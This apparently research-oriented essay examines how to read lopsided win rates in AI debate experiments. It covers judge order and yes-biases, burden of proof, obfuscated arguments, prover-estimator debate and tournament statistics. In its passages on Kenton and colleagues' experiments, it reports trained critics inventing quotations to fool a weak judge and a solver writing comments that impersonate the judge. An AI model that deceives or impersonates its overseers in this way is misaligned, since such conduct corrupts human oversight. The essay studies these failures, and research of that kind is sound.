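Speaking order can help either side. When debaters take turns, the second speaker can answer every speech by the first, but the first can't answer the second's last speech. However, the first speaker introduces the subject, which may shape how the judge reads the rest of the debate. This could matter more when the judge starts with no knowledge of the subject, as the readers of the detective debates did. Which effect is larger probably depends on the judge and the format.

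Evidence from other formats is similarly mixed. Liu, Liu and He (2024), in *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation*, had models judge debates between people on the website debate.org. GPT-3.5 picked the last speaker about 64% of the time, in a sample where first and last speakers had won equally often. Always predicting a win for the last speaker also matched the votes of the website's human audiences 68% of the time, but different people argued the two sides, so differences in ability may have contributed.

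Speaking first seems to help more when the participants settle the question among themselves. *When Order Matters* (2026) reports that, in discussions that ended in a majority answer, a strong model influenced the result more when it spoke first than when it spoke last. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) found that, in debates on abortion, climate change and gun violence, all the models expressed more right-leaning attitudes early on if the Republican spoke first, and more left-leaning ones if the Democrat did. The difference had mostly disappeared by the closing remarks, so a verdict after one round might show an order effect that a verdict after the full debate would not.

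Judges can also favour a position on the page when they compare two finished texts. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), swapping the order of two summaries reversed the verdict in 24% of pairs when GPT-OSS-120b was the judge and in 53% when DeepSeek-V3.1 was. In the cases where a swap changed the verdict in *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the later text in both orders 794 times and the earlier text once. DeepSeek-V4-Flash favoured the later text much less strongly, by 68 cases to 38.

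Averaging over both speaking orders can hide how strongly a judge prefers the later text. Suppose a judge picks the later text in 53% of debates, whatever it contains, and picks A in all the others. A's average win rate is then 47% + ½ × 53% = 73.5%. A record close to 72–28 could therefore come from a judge that prefers A every time the content decides the verdict. Separate win rates for each order would show this, because A would win 100% of the time when it came second and 47% when it came first.

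### A preference for "Pro" or "yes"

Liu, Liu and He also found that GPT-3.5 favoured certain labels, such as "B" over "A". After they shuffled the labels and the order in which the prompt listed the two sides, GPT-3.5 still favoured "Pro", the side agreeing with the motion. They suggested that the model might tend to agree with whatever statement was being debated. The remaining bias was less obvious in GPT-4. Both models date from 2023, so these results are weak evidence about current judges.

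More recent debates favored the other side. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) reports that AI judges gave the Opposition the win in 71.7% of its 60 policy debates, the same debates in which both sides were so overconfident. Different models argued each motion, roles were balanced, and each side wrote its speech without seeing the opponent's speech for that round. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the result (43 wins in 60 debates, Wilson interval 59% to 81%). But there were only six motions, and the Opposition may have had the better case on most of them. To distinguish a bias against "Pro" from a set of weak motions, researchers would also have to run each motion in reverse, so that Pro defends the position the Opposition held before.

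Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, did this for direct questions, without debates. He asked ten recent models about moral dilemmas in pairs of matched wordings, such as whether they approved of an action and whether they opposed it. A model that approves should answer "yes" to one and "no" to the other. Let p₊ be how often the model supports the action when support means answering "yes", and p₋ how often it does so when support means answering "no". Then

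pull towards "yes" = p₊ − p₋

A model with a settled view scores 0, one that always answers "yes" scores 1, and one that always answers "no" scores −1.

With reasoning switched off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a bias score of −0.91 when "yes" was printed first. Huang also reversed the printed order, which split the score into −0.70 for a bias against the word "yes" and −0.21 for a bias against the first option. Switching reasoning on removed most of the overall bias. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna looked almost unbiased on the same yes/no questions, at −0.08, but when neutral labels such as A and B replaced "yes" and "no", it favored the verdict that affirmed the question by 0.42.

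A pull of 0.42 means choosing the affirmative verdict 71% of the time, averaged over the two wordings. If a judge had the same pull when judging debates and no other preference, the affirmative side could win 71 of 100 debates because of the pull alone. The models Huang tested differed in the size and direction of their pulls, so no single correction would work for every judge. Since Luna's bias appeared only with neutral labels, researchers should also test a judge in the answer format their debates use.

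Wording changed the result most on dilemmas where a model had almost no preference between the options, and it had little effect where the preference was strong. Wording alone is therefore most likely to produce a lopsided win rate on questions with two evenly matched answers.

### Burden of proof and the default option

In a debate about whether to adopt a policy, supporters usually have more to prove. They have to show that the policy would work and that its benefits would outweigh its drawbacks, while opponents can win by raising enough doubt. An undecided judge may pick "no" because it leaves things as they are.

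Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, measured this preference for inaction by reversing the outcome of doing nothing. In one scenario, a driver has hit a deer, and a friend can end its suffering. The friend waits for permission in one version, and in the other will go ahead unless the driver stops them. Doing nothing leaves the deer alive in the first version but not in the second, so a model that recommends doing nothing in both can't be basing its choice on the outcome.

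The share of the 218 scenarios in which models recommended holding back both times ranged from 6% for GPT-4o to 55% for Gemma 3 12B, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 18% and GLM-4.6 at 25%. Some models leaned towards action instead. Gemini 2.0 Flash recommended stepping in both times in 23% of scenarios and holding back both times in 6%. These figures are higher than they would be for typical dilemmas, because Lee and colleagues selected scenarios on which AI personas with different moral philosophies disagreed. On a random sample from the full set, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recommended holding back both times in 8% of scenarios.

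Experimenters need to run the version with the default reversed separately and compare the answers, because telling the judge to imagine the reversal can increase its bias toward inaction. When Lee and colleagues gave eight models that instruction, the average rate of choosing inaction in both versions rose from 30% to 57%. Asking the models to reason step by step cut that rate to 14%, but the rate of choosing action in both versions rose from 6% to 14%.

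One set of debates about the driving charge could start from the premise that entry will stay free unless the council votes for the charge, and another from the premise that the charge will begin in January unless the council votes to stop it. If the charge wins far more often in the second set, the choice of default explains part of the result.

### The choice of rival

A side win rate always compares an answer with one particular alternative. For each mystery, Liu and colleagues chose as the rival the innocent suspect whom readers had, on balance, accused most. In the story of a missing briefcase, 71% of the judges who explained their verdicts chose the innocent suspect and only 29% chose the culprit, though the innocent suspect's accuser also spoke first. The same case against the culprit might have beaten a case against a less suspicious rival.

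The same problem arises on policy questions with more than two possible answers. Suppose the driving charge beats leaving things alone in 72% of debates, and a rush-hour ban on lorries beats leaving things alone in 85%. If the strengths of the three options add up in log-odds, as Elo ratings assume, then the odds that the charge beats the ban are

(72/28) ÷ (85/15) = 0.45

which gives the charge only about 31% of the wins. The 72–28 record would still be accurate, but a reader who took it as a reason to introduce the charge would be overlooking a stronger option.

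### Asking the same question three ways

To test for a preference for "yes", researchers can restate the question so that "yes" supports the other side. They could run three sets of self-play debates about the charge, each balanced for speaking order:

1. Should the city adopt the driving charge?
2. Should the city reject the driving charge?
3. Which should the city choose, the driving charge or free entry?

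The copy defending the charge argues "yes" in the first set, "no" in the second and a named option in the third. Researchers should record how often the charge wins, not how often "yes" wins. This table shows what different causes would predict if the charge won 72% of the first set:

| Cause of the 72% | Adopt? | Reject? | Charge or free entry? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A real difference in support | 72% | 72% | 72% |
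| A pull towards "yes" and nothing else | 72% | 28% | 50% |
| Some of each | 72% | 44% | 58% |

If support is the cause, "yes" should win 72% of the first set and 28% of the second, because the judge favours the charge whether it is the "yes" or the "no" answer. If a pull towards "yes" is the cause, "yes" should win 72% of both sets. In the mixed case, Huang's formula gives a pull of 0.72 − 0.44 = 0.28. Averaging the two rates gives the charge 58%, and the third set should be close to that if naming the options adds no bias.

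A hundred debates per wording would be enough to detect the mixed case, because the 28-point difference would have a margin of error of about 13 points. To cut the margin to 5 points at win rates near 72%, researchers would need roughly 620 debates per wording.

The wordings also have to mean the same thing. "Reject" may sound more final than "don't adopt", and a judge could reasonably respond to that difference. Huang used 12 matched pairs for each dilemma, changing only the verb within each pair, so that one awkward phrase couldn't decide the result. For debates, it would help to run the test in two stages. The first would remove any "yes" or "no" from the speeches in old transcripts, then show them to the judge with only the question reworded, to isolate the judge's reaction to the wording. The second would run new debates, to include any change in how the two copies argue.

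Another option is to avoid fixed answers. Huang had models state their decisions in their own words and a separate model record which course each had chosen. The models committed to a course in 97.5% of responses, and two recording models agreed on 99.3% of the responses they both scored. A judge could give its debate verdicts in the same way, which would remove any influence from the printed labels.

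### What swapping and restating leave behind

Swapping the speaking order doesn't cancel an advantage that helps one side more than the other. A complicated case for the charge might benefit greatly from the last word, because nobody could then raise a new objection to it, while a simple case for free entry might do equally well either way. If the side defending the charge won 94% of debates when it spoke last and 50% when it spoke first, its average would still be 72%.

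Restating the question removes a preference for "yes", for "no" or for whichever side supports the motion. It doesn't remove a preference for the status quo, because free entry is the current arrangement in all three wordings. Removing that preference requires the reversed default, where paid entry is the current arrangement. Restating the question also leaves unchanged the choice of rival answer and the connotations of words shared by all three versions. For example, a judge might dislike "charge" but accept "fee". If one answer tends to attract more technical language, it will probably do so in every version.

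If a charge wins about 72% of debates in all three wordings, whichever side speaks first, speaking order and the word "yes" probably don't explain its lead. But a judge biased toward the charge from the start would give the same three results, and so would a debating model that could generate only arguments for the charge.

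## When is the wrong side easier to argue?

Suppose the judge has no opinion about the driving charge, the wording is fair and the debating model can produce the main arguments on both sides. "Yes" could still win 72 of 100 debates without being better supported, because it may be easier to argue convincingly in a few hundred words. A side's ease of arguing is how easily a debater can make a convincing case for it within the debate's limits, whether or not it is right.

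### Why a good case can be hard to make

The wrong side can be easier to argue when the correct answer rests on long or technical reasoning. An engineer may know that a bridge will eventually crack under a certain kind of lorry. Her opponent can point out in one sentence that these lorries cross it every day without trouble. She has to explain how repeated loads weaken steel and why the damage doesn't show, and she may reach the word limit before she can apply this to the bridge.

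The wrong side can also be easier to argue when the right answer is counterintuitive. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens one of the other two doors to reveal a goat and offers the contestant the remaining door. Switching wins two times in three. But a debater can argue that each door has an even chance because only two are left, and a judge who has never seen the puzzle will probably find that step natural, even with no prior opinion about the answer.

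Sometimes the decisive evidence can't be presented in the debate. Barnes and Christiano (2020) argue in *Debate update* that experts are often justified in being 90% confident of an answer even when they couldn't write out an argument that a layperson could check at every step. Part of the expert's confidence comes from having seen many similar cases. A doctor who has treated hundreds of children may rightly feel that one of them is seriously ill but still lose a debate to someone with a list of normal test results.

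### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano encountered this problem in experiments where people debated physics questions. They chose judges who reasoned well but got at least one easy physics problem wrong. The debaters broke their arguments into smaller claims, then debated one disputed claim at a time. Barnes and Christiano prevented several kinds of cheating, such as giving evasive answers and changing a word's meaning halfway through, but they had no fix for what they call obfuscated arguments. These are long arguments with a fatal error that neither debater can locate, even though both know the conclusion is false.

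The driving charge can illustrate how such an argument works. Suppose both copies of the model know from other cities that the charge won't lengthen journeys. The copy that has to argue that it will can make two claims:

1. Delivery traffic will rise after the charge.
2. If delivery traffic rises, journeys will get longer.

Together these claims imply that journeys will get longer, which is wrong, so one of them must be false. But if neither copy can predict delivery traffic, neither knows which claim is false, and the honest copy can only reply that there is a mistake somewhere.

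The dishonest copy can then defend each claim with two more, built in the same way. Exactly one of the four is false, and each has a 25% chance of being the false one. After ten rounds of splitting, there are 1,024 claims, and only one is false. A judge who checked 100 of them at random would have less than a 10% chance of finding it.

In the debate about counting primes, Bob won because he could always tell which half of the range contained Alice's error. In an example from Barnes and Christiano, the honest debater lacks that ability. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that a quick test shows to be composite, meaning it is a product of smaller numbers. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. At least one claim is false, but an opponent who could reliably tell which one could also factor the number, and nobody has published its factors.

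Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a judge for long, since the honest debater could explain that finding factors is much harder than running the test. The physics questions worried them more. As far as they could tell, they could build an obfuscated argument for every question they had been studying, and these arguments looked much like honest ones.

Honest arguments can also be long and fragile. One honest physics argument had about 30 claims when less than half of it was written out, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater. If a judge is 98% sure of each of 30 independent claims, and the conclusion needs all of them, the judge should be only about 55% sure of the conclusion. A dishonest opponent can say that there is probably an error somewhere, which is what an honest debater says about an obfuscated argument. A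 judge who distrusts long arguments to avoid accepting false conclusions will therefore also reject some true ones.

Self-play makes the problem worse because both copies tend to miss the same flaws, and the copy making the argument doesn't need to intend any deception. But Barnes and Christiano didn't measure how often these arguments win or systematically test whether other experts could find the errors. They also thought the tactic mattered less in free-form debates, where a dishonest debater can already be vague or change the subject. Most self-play debates are short and free-form, so obfuscation in this strict sense probably explains few 72–28 records. The simpler problem, that one side needs a longer argument than the format allows, is probably more common.

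Requiring debaters to give the full argument is not enough to avoid this difficulty. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out that an AI may reach an answer through a short chain of reasoning that people can't follow, while the version people can follow is far too long to write down.

### Making the opponent estimate instead of search

One response is to stop requiring the honest debater to find the flaw. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the two debaters different jobs. The prover, Alice, answers the question and breaks her argument into claims. The estimator, Bob, estimates how likely each claim is to be true, taking into account how the claims depend on one another. Alice then picks a claim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. She breaks that claim down, and they continue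 until they reach a claim small enough for a person to check.

Alice scores points when Bob's estimates are inconsistent between rounds or wrong at the final check, but only if she predicted the direction of the error. She loses points if she predicted the wrong direction.

Suppose Alice makes ten claims, one of them is false, and neither player knows which. Bob can say that each claim has a 90% chance of being true but that exactly one is false, so her argument as a whole fails. If Alice insists that 90% is too low for the claim she picks, she gains 0.1 points nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 points one time in ten, so her average gain is zero. She can gain on average only if she knows something about the claims that Bob's estimates leave out, and an obfuscated argument gives her no such knowledge.

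Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can keep a dishonest Alice's average gains small with computing effort comparable to hers, however she breaks up the argument. An honest Alice can also beat any Bob, but this requires two assumptions. She has to be able to answer every claim that comes up, and her argument has to be stable. If each claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, stability means that

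chance that the conclusion is wrong ≤ ρ × ε

where ρ is a fixed number, preferably a small one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies found effective. To overturn that majority, a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong, which gives ρ = 4. An argument that needs every claim to hold is less stable. The bridge that is safe only if all ten of its parts are sound has ρ = 10, because a 10% chance of error in each part could, if the errors never coincided, make the conclusion wrong every time.

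The difference matters because the payoff guaranteed to an honest Alice is only 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels in the argument. With three levels, that is 1/256 for the drug and 1/10,000 for an argument like the bridge's. Bob's work also includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims Alice offers at once. That factor is 64 for two claims and more than a billion for ten.

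The protocol rejects correct arguments that are too unstable, because it can't distinguish them from false arguments with the same structure. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as the safer mistake. Their protocol therefore protects the judge from obfuscated lies, but some right answers remain hard to defend. Alice needs only one stable argument for her answer, but some questions may not have one.

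The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in how the original theorem defined stability. The theorem describes idealised players, and experiments are needed to show whether language models can learn to estimate as Bob does. Ordinary self-play debates don't score probabilities in this way, so this protection doesn't apply to their win rates.

### When one side only has to attack

Supporters of a policy usually have more to prove than its opponents, even when the question is fairly worded. Suppose the case for the driving charge has five steps, all true, and the judge rejects it if any step seems to fail. If each step independently has a 77.5% chance of surviving a challenge, the whole case survives 28% of the time. The debater arguing "no" then wins 72 debates out of 100 without giving any true reason against the charge.

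In their mathematics experiments, Kenton and colleagues usually trained the solver and its critic together. They also ran a version in which they kept the solver fixed and trained only the critic, this time with access to the correct answers. The critic learned to mark solutions right or wrong reasonably well when they rewarded it for doing so itself, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the right verdict. They concluded that getting a judge to adopt the true solution is "considerably harder to learn" than pointing out mistakes or exploiting the judge's blind spots.

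The experiment doesn't cleanly compare attack with defence, because the critic had to support correct solutions as well as refute wrong ones, and the scores from the two versions aren't directly comparable. The judge's verdicts may also have been too inconsistent to learn from, or too hard to change. Still, the critic could evidently recognise right answers much better than it could persuade the judge of them.

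The researchers instructed some critics in the main experiments to confirm correct solutions but rewarded them only for convincing the judge that a solution was wrong, and these critics ended up behaving like those instructed to attack. They pointed out real gaps, but they also complained about ambiguities such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. Those complaints rarely won a majority of the judge's votes. But when Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem, and the judge often accepted these claims.

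Letting the solver reply to the critic helped considerably under the weakened judge, making the solver almost as accurate as one trained under the normal judge without a rebuttal. The reply gave no advantage under the normal judge. The solver could also be dishonest, since without a critic it learned to write comments impersonating the judge. So an attacker doesn't always have the advantage, and how much it gains from having less to defend depends partly on whether the judge can check the attack.

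For the driving charge, a researcher could require the copy arguing "no" to defend a forecast of traffic without the charge, so that the copy arguing "yes" would also have something to attack. If "no" won 72% of the original debates and 50% of the new ones, most of its lead probably came from having nothing to defend.

### The same statistic in debating tournaments

Human debaters have long argued sides they didn't choose, and tournaments often publish how many debates each side of a motion won. Tabbycat's *Standings Rules* explains how Tabbycat, a program for running tournaments, tests whether a motion was balanced. It starts by assuming that both sides of the motion should win equally often and calculates a chi-squared statistic, which measures how far the results depart from that. For two sides,

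χ² = (wins for one side − wins for the other)² / total debates

In 2024, teams at one tournament debated whether schools in wealthy areas should have compulsory empathy-building programmes that simulate poverty and disability. SISDC's *Motion Statistics* lists 26 wins for the proposition and 11 for the opposition, so

χ² = (26 − 11)² / 37 = 225 / 37 ≈ 6.1

If the motion were balanced and the teams equal, χ² would exceed 5.4 about 2% of the time and 6.6 about 1% of the time. The program reports the strictest level the result passes, so the page labels this motion "imbalanced at 2% level".

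The proposition won 70% of the 37 debates, close to the 72% in the driving charge example, but with so few debates the Wilson interval runs from 54% to 83%. Six motions were debated in full rounds at this tournament, and if all six had been balanced, there would still have been an 11% chance that at least one reached the 2% level. The lower grades mean very little. Two of the other motions, with results of 23–14 and 21–16, were graded "imbalanced at 50% level", which a fair motion would reach half the time.

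Tabbycat describes its grade as a measure of the "fairness of the motion". An organiser who sees 26–11 is meant to ask whether the motion was easier for one side, not to conclude that schools should introduce the programmes. Even an inference about fairness depends on which teams argued which side. Another tournament's *Motion Statistics* lists one motion, about regretting the eastern enlargement of the European Union, for two rounds. The proposition won 9 debates to 6 in one round and lost 13 to 2 in the other. Unless one of those entries is a mistake, the teams or judges must have made a large difference. Self-play removes the difference between teams, so a lopsided self-play record is better evidence of a difference between the sides than the same record from a tournament.

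Some tournaments also record which motions teams refuse to debate. At Australs, an Australasian championship, each team could veto a motion, presumably the one that looked worst for its side. Australs' *Motion Statistics* (2015) shows that 22 negative teams and 4 affirmative teams vetoed a motion regretting Iraq's payments to citizens who killed militants. Yet the negative won 10 of the 14 debates on it. The negative side may have been easier to argue than it looked, or perhaps only teams with a good negative case let the motion through. Before self-play debates, researchers could similarly ask a model which side it would choose to argue in order to win. Its choice may differ from the side it would call correct.

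### Advantages that recur across motions

If one side has an advantage on almost every motion, the format is a more likely cause than the merits. In *Comparing Experienced Judges and Lay Judges*, Eric Barnes studied 20 university debates from 2014, each with two government teams and two opposition teams. Expert judges and separate panels of people who had never debated competitively ranked the four teams. Both kinds of judge tended to rank the opening government team lower and the closing opposition team higher.

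The pattern was stronger among the inexperienced judges, so Barnes concluded that it came from the positions and not from habits that debaters teach each other. A similar pattern appeared in seven years of results from the same tournament and at the 2014 world championship. But the opening government team speaks first and the closing opposition team speaks last, so the pattern could come from the advantage of attacking, the effect of speaking order, or both.

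Henson and Dorasil (2014), in *Judging Bias in Competitive Academic Debate*, also found a side bias in a US high-school championship from 2004 to 2009. They accounted for differences in team quality by assuming that if team A beats team B, A should also beat the teams B beats. At college level, Craig Hennigan and Dillon Brouwer built a dataset covering twelve years of one-on-one debates to test for bias both overall and by topic, according to UNLV. Testing for both is useful because only a bias confined to one topic might reflect the merits of a particular motion.

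The side defending a proposal isn't always at a disadvantage. In *Winning on the Merits* (2017), Wang, Beauchamp and colleagues studied 118 public debates between experts, and supporters of the motion won 60. A live audience voted before and after each debate, and the side that gained more votes won.

### Separating strong arguments from good style

Wang and colleagues studied whether the arguments or the speakers' style decided those debates. They built a model that divided each debate into about 14 topics and estimated whether each topic was strong or weak for each side. In a debate on abolishing the death penalty, for example, the execution of innocent people might be a strong topic for abolition. The model inferred strength from language that tended to accompany winning arguments, then used both strength and style to predict who had won debates it had not been trained on.

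The model that used both language features and topic strength was right 73.7% of the time, compared with 66.1% without topic strength. Three people who didn't know the results read the arguments in 20 of the debates. They rated 44.4% of the winners' coherent topics as strong, compared with 30.1% of the losers', although they often disagreed about individual topics.

When winners changed the topic, they moved to one that was strong for them 61.4% of the time, compared with 53.6% for losers. Simply counting each side's good arguments is therefore misleading, because a side can have many and still lose by focusing on weaker ones.

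But a topic can be strong in this sense without being good evidence. Wang and colleagues suggest that the gory details of a murder may be inherently persuasive for supporters of the death penalty. Those details could persuade an audience in any style of speech, yet they may be little help in judging whether executions deter crime or how often courts convict the wrong person. So the study gives some reason to think that content matters beyond style, but it doesn't show whether the persuasive content was also the better evidence.

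### Two readings of a one-sided motion

A 26–11 result could mean that the proposition had the better case or that its case was easier to make. Tournament organisers don't need to know which, since either makes the contest unfair. A motion to bring back child labour in mines would be unfair to the team defending it because that team would be wrong. So organisers can call a motion unfair and still think the winning side is right.

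A lopsided win record is less likely to reflect real support in debating tournaments than elsewhere, because organisers try to pick motions on which both sides have a reasonable case and leave out most of those with an obvious answer. If a motion still turns out lopsided, they have probably misjudged how easy each side was to argue, or the stronger teams happened to be on one side. A city that asks a model about a driving charge hasn't chosen the question for balance, so one answer may be much better than the other, and a lopsided record is somewhat more likely to reflect that.

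Changing the limits of the debate can help distinguish the two. If "yes" wins 72% of debates with 450 words a side but only 50% with 2,000, the shorter limit was probably keeping out good arguments for "no". If "yes" still wins 72% with 2,000 words, length isn't the explanation, although the case for "no" might still depend on experience that words can't convey. The test needs a judge that can follow long debates.

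### Would stronger debaters help?

A stronger debater could shrink a misleading advantage by arguing the difficult case more briefly or clearly. In the puzzle with the car, it might ask the judge to imagine 100 doors, with the host opening 98 of them, which makes the reason to switch much easier to see. In the story experiments of Khan and colleagues, the correct side's advantage grew as debaters became more persuasive, but those debaters could use verified quotes.

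Better debaters won't remove the wrong side's advantage if it comes from the format or the problem itself. In the debate about the ten-part bridge, the "safe" side loses even with perfect play. And if finding the flaw in an argument is as hard as factoring RSA-2048, a somewhat cleverer opponent still won't find it. The advantage can even grow with training if it comes from the judge's weaknesses. The critics that Kenton and colleagues trained without a word limit got better at winning by writing more. If they had been defending the wrong side of an open question, more training would have made their win record more misleading.

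Researchers could test this by repeating the debates with the same judge and a more capable model on both sides. If the win rate for "yes" fell from 72% to 55%, the weaker model had probably been missing good arguments for "no", though the stronger model might also have found better ways to mislead the judge into choosing "no". A rise to 85% would be just as ambiguous, because a stronger debater can be better both at arguing a good case and at exploiting a gullible judge. Researchers would learn more from reading how the new debaters' arguments differed than from the change in the win rate.

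## How much should a lopsided record change one's mind?

If "yes" wins 72 of 100 debates about the driving charge, its lead could come from better support, the judge's prior opinion, the debating model's belief, favourable framing, or "yes" being easier to argue. Usually several of these contribute. How far a reader should move towards "yes" depends on how much of the lead remains after accounting for causes other than better support, and on how often answers with that kind of lead turn out to be wrong.

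### One number, five causes

The simplest model adds the causes together in log-odds:

log-odds of A winning = support + judge prior + debater belief + framing advantage + ease of arguing

Each term is positive if it helps A and negative if it helps B. With natural logarithms, a win rate of 50% is 0 and a win rate of 72% is 0.94. The debates reveal only the total, and very different combinations can produce it:

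| | Support | Judge prior | Debater belief | Framing | Ease of arguing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The charge has the better case | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0.94 |
| The two cases are equal | 0 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.94 |
| The charge has the worse case | −0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

Some earlier work also adds influences in this way. Khan and colleagues rated debaters with Elo, which treats strengths as additive in log-odds. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) represents a language model's belief as its prior log-odds plus a term for what it has just read.

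Researchers can estimate three of the five terms. They can measure the judge prior by asking the judge the question without any arguments, and much of the framing advantage by swapping speakers and restating the question. Repeating the debates with a model that holds the opposite opinion gives a rough estimate of debater belief. If the estimates are 0.30, 0.14 and 0.10, as in the bottom row, they explain 0.54 of the 0.94. The remaining 0.40 alone would give "yes" about 60% of the wins.

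That 0.40 is the sum of support and ease of arguing. Both belong to the answer, so swapping the speakers or rewording the question removes neither. Both also affect the verdict only through the arguments, so support of 0.40 with no difference in ease would produce the same win rates as support of −0.50 with a 0.90 advantage in ease. Raising the word limit tests for only one kind of difference in ease. Fully separating the two terms requires information from outside the debates, such as the right answer.

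### Where the terms may not add

A judge's prior may change how much weight the arguments get, instead of just adding to them. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, gave nine language models evidence about a possibly biased coin, either as a list of 64 tosses or as a summary of the number of heads and tails. They then showed the models 16 new tosses. An ideal reasoner would give the old evidence the weight of 64 tosses in both cases. The models gave it the weight of 20 to 53 tosses after seeing the list, and 9 to 151 after seeing the summary.

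In five of the six models that the researchers could study most closely, the two forms of evidence shifted the estimates differently even when the starting estimates matched. Similarly, two judges might each pick "yes" 70% of the time before a debate but respond very differently to the same transcript, because one holds its opinion more firmly.

Judges can also react too strongly. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, showed models up to 16 experimental results bearing on a biological hypothesis and asked for a probability after each one. They measured the weight a model gave each result by the change in its log-odds, which removes the effect of the model's starting opinion. The models tended to change their probabilities more than the results justified, and the order of the results also affected those probabilities.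 Arguments that shift a judge's log-odds a lot may therefore not justify so large a shift.

The belief and support terms can also overlap. If good studies of driving charges led the debating model to believe "yes", part of its belief comes from the support for "yes". Subtracting the whole belief term would remove some of that support.

Finally, the size of a term depends on how much the debates vary. If all 100 debates about the charge are nearly identical, a slight lean in the judge can decide every one. The same lean would decide fewer if each side sometimes had much better arguments than the other. The model helps keep track of the causes, but its figures are rough.

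### Correcting for the judge's starting opinion

The correction for the judge is a subtraction:

shift = log-odds of A's share after the debates − log-odds of A's share before them

Here it is for two imaginary judges:

| | A's share before | A's share after | Log-odds before | Log-odds after | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge who leans towards A | 70% | 75% | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.25 |
| Judge who leans towards B | 30% | 55% | −0.85 | 0.20 | 1.05 |

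The 55% record is stronger evidence for A than the 75% record, although it is less lopsided. The debates multiplied the odds of a verdict for A by about 2.9 with the judge who leaned towards B, and by only 1.3 with the judge who leaned towards A. These figures measure changes in the judges' behaviour, and a reader shouldn't multiply their own odds by 2.9, because the framing, the debaters' own beliefs and how easy each answer was to argue for may have contributed to the shift.

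The shift is also less precise than the win rate, because both shares have sampling error. With 100 direct answers and 100 debates, the margin of error is about 0.6 for each judge. The shift of 1.05 is clearly above zero, but the shift of 0.25 could easily be chance. Researchers would need about 600 of each to distinguish a shift of 0.25 from zero.

The same subtraction changes the ranking of the judges that Carro and colleagues tested in 2026. The correct side won far more often with GPT-5.2 as judge than with people, but the debates moved people further towards the correct answer, by 0.66 in log-odds compared with 0.52 for GPT-5.2. They moved Claude Sonnet 4 away from it by 0.43. These shifts are approximate because each combines many questions on which the judges had different starting opinions.

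### Two ways to be right 76% of the time

After these corrections, the usual measure of how much evidence 100 debates provide is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the record is if A is right than if B is right. Multiplying a reader's earlier odds for A by this ratio gives the odds the reader should give A after seeing the record.

In the story experiments of Khan and colleagues, the correct side won 76% of self-play debates with a model judge. A single win for A therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.76/0.24, or about 3.2. We can't necessarily multiply by 3.2 again for each further win on the same question, because 76% is an average and the correct side's chance of winning may vary widely between questions.

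We can call a set of questions steady if the correct side has a 76% chance of winning each debate on every question, and all-or-nothing if the correct side wins every debate on 76% of the questions and loses every debate on the rest.

| | Steady questions | All-or-nothing questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one debate | 76% | 76% |
| Accuracy of the majority of 25 debates | 99.8% | 76% |
| Likelihood ratio of a 25–0 record | about 3 trillion | about 3.2 |

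More debates average out the judge's errors on steady questions, where those errors are random, but on all-or-nothing questions any error recurs in every debate on the question, so 24 more debates add nothing to the first. Liu (2026), in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, draws the same contrast for models that answer a question repeatedly. In Liu's analysis, as the number of votes grows, the majority's accuracy approaches the share of questions on which a single vote is more likely right than wrong.

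More votes can make the result less accurate. *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) found that extra calls to a model raise accuracy on easy questions and lower it on hard ones. If the correct side has a 40% chance of winning each debate, it will lead after one debate 40% of the time, but after 100 debates it will almost always be behind.

Like Condorcet's jury theorem, the figure of 3 trillion assumes that votes are independent and each more likely to be right than wrong. Dietrich (2008), in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, explains why we can't justify both assumptions at once. Votes may be independent once the question and its circumstances are fixed, but we usually know only that voters are right more than half the time on average over many questions. To know that the correct side has a 76% chance on this particular question, a reader would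 have to know that the question isn't misleading, which can be harder than finding the answer.

### How similar the errors are

Repeated verdicts by the same model are much closer to the all-or-nothing case. Yang and colleagues had models judge the same pairs of texts several times and measured the correlation between their errors, which is 0 for steady questions and 1 for all-or-nothing questions. On one set of difficult comparisons, the correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax judges. Using five votes instead of one raised the smallest Qwen3 judge's accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%.

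Predictions of the juries' accuracy that treated the votes as independent were typically off by 8 to 9 percentage points. Yang and colleagues cut the error to less than 1 point with a beta-binomial model, in which the chance of a correct verdict varies from question to question along a curve that can be bell-shaped, lopsided or U-shaped.

Applying that model to debates shows how quickly the evidential value of a 72–28 record falls. These figures assume that the correct side wins 76% of debates on average:

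| Correlation between debates on the same question | Likelihood ratio of a 72–28 record |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 10²² |
| 0.05 | about 2,400 |
| 0.2 | about 7 |
| 0.5 | about 1.6 |

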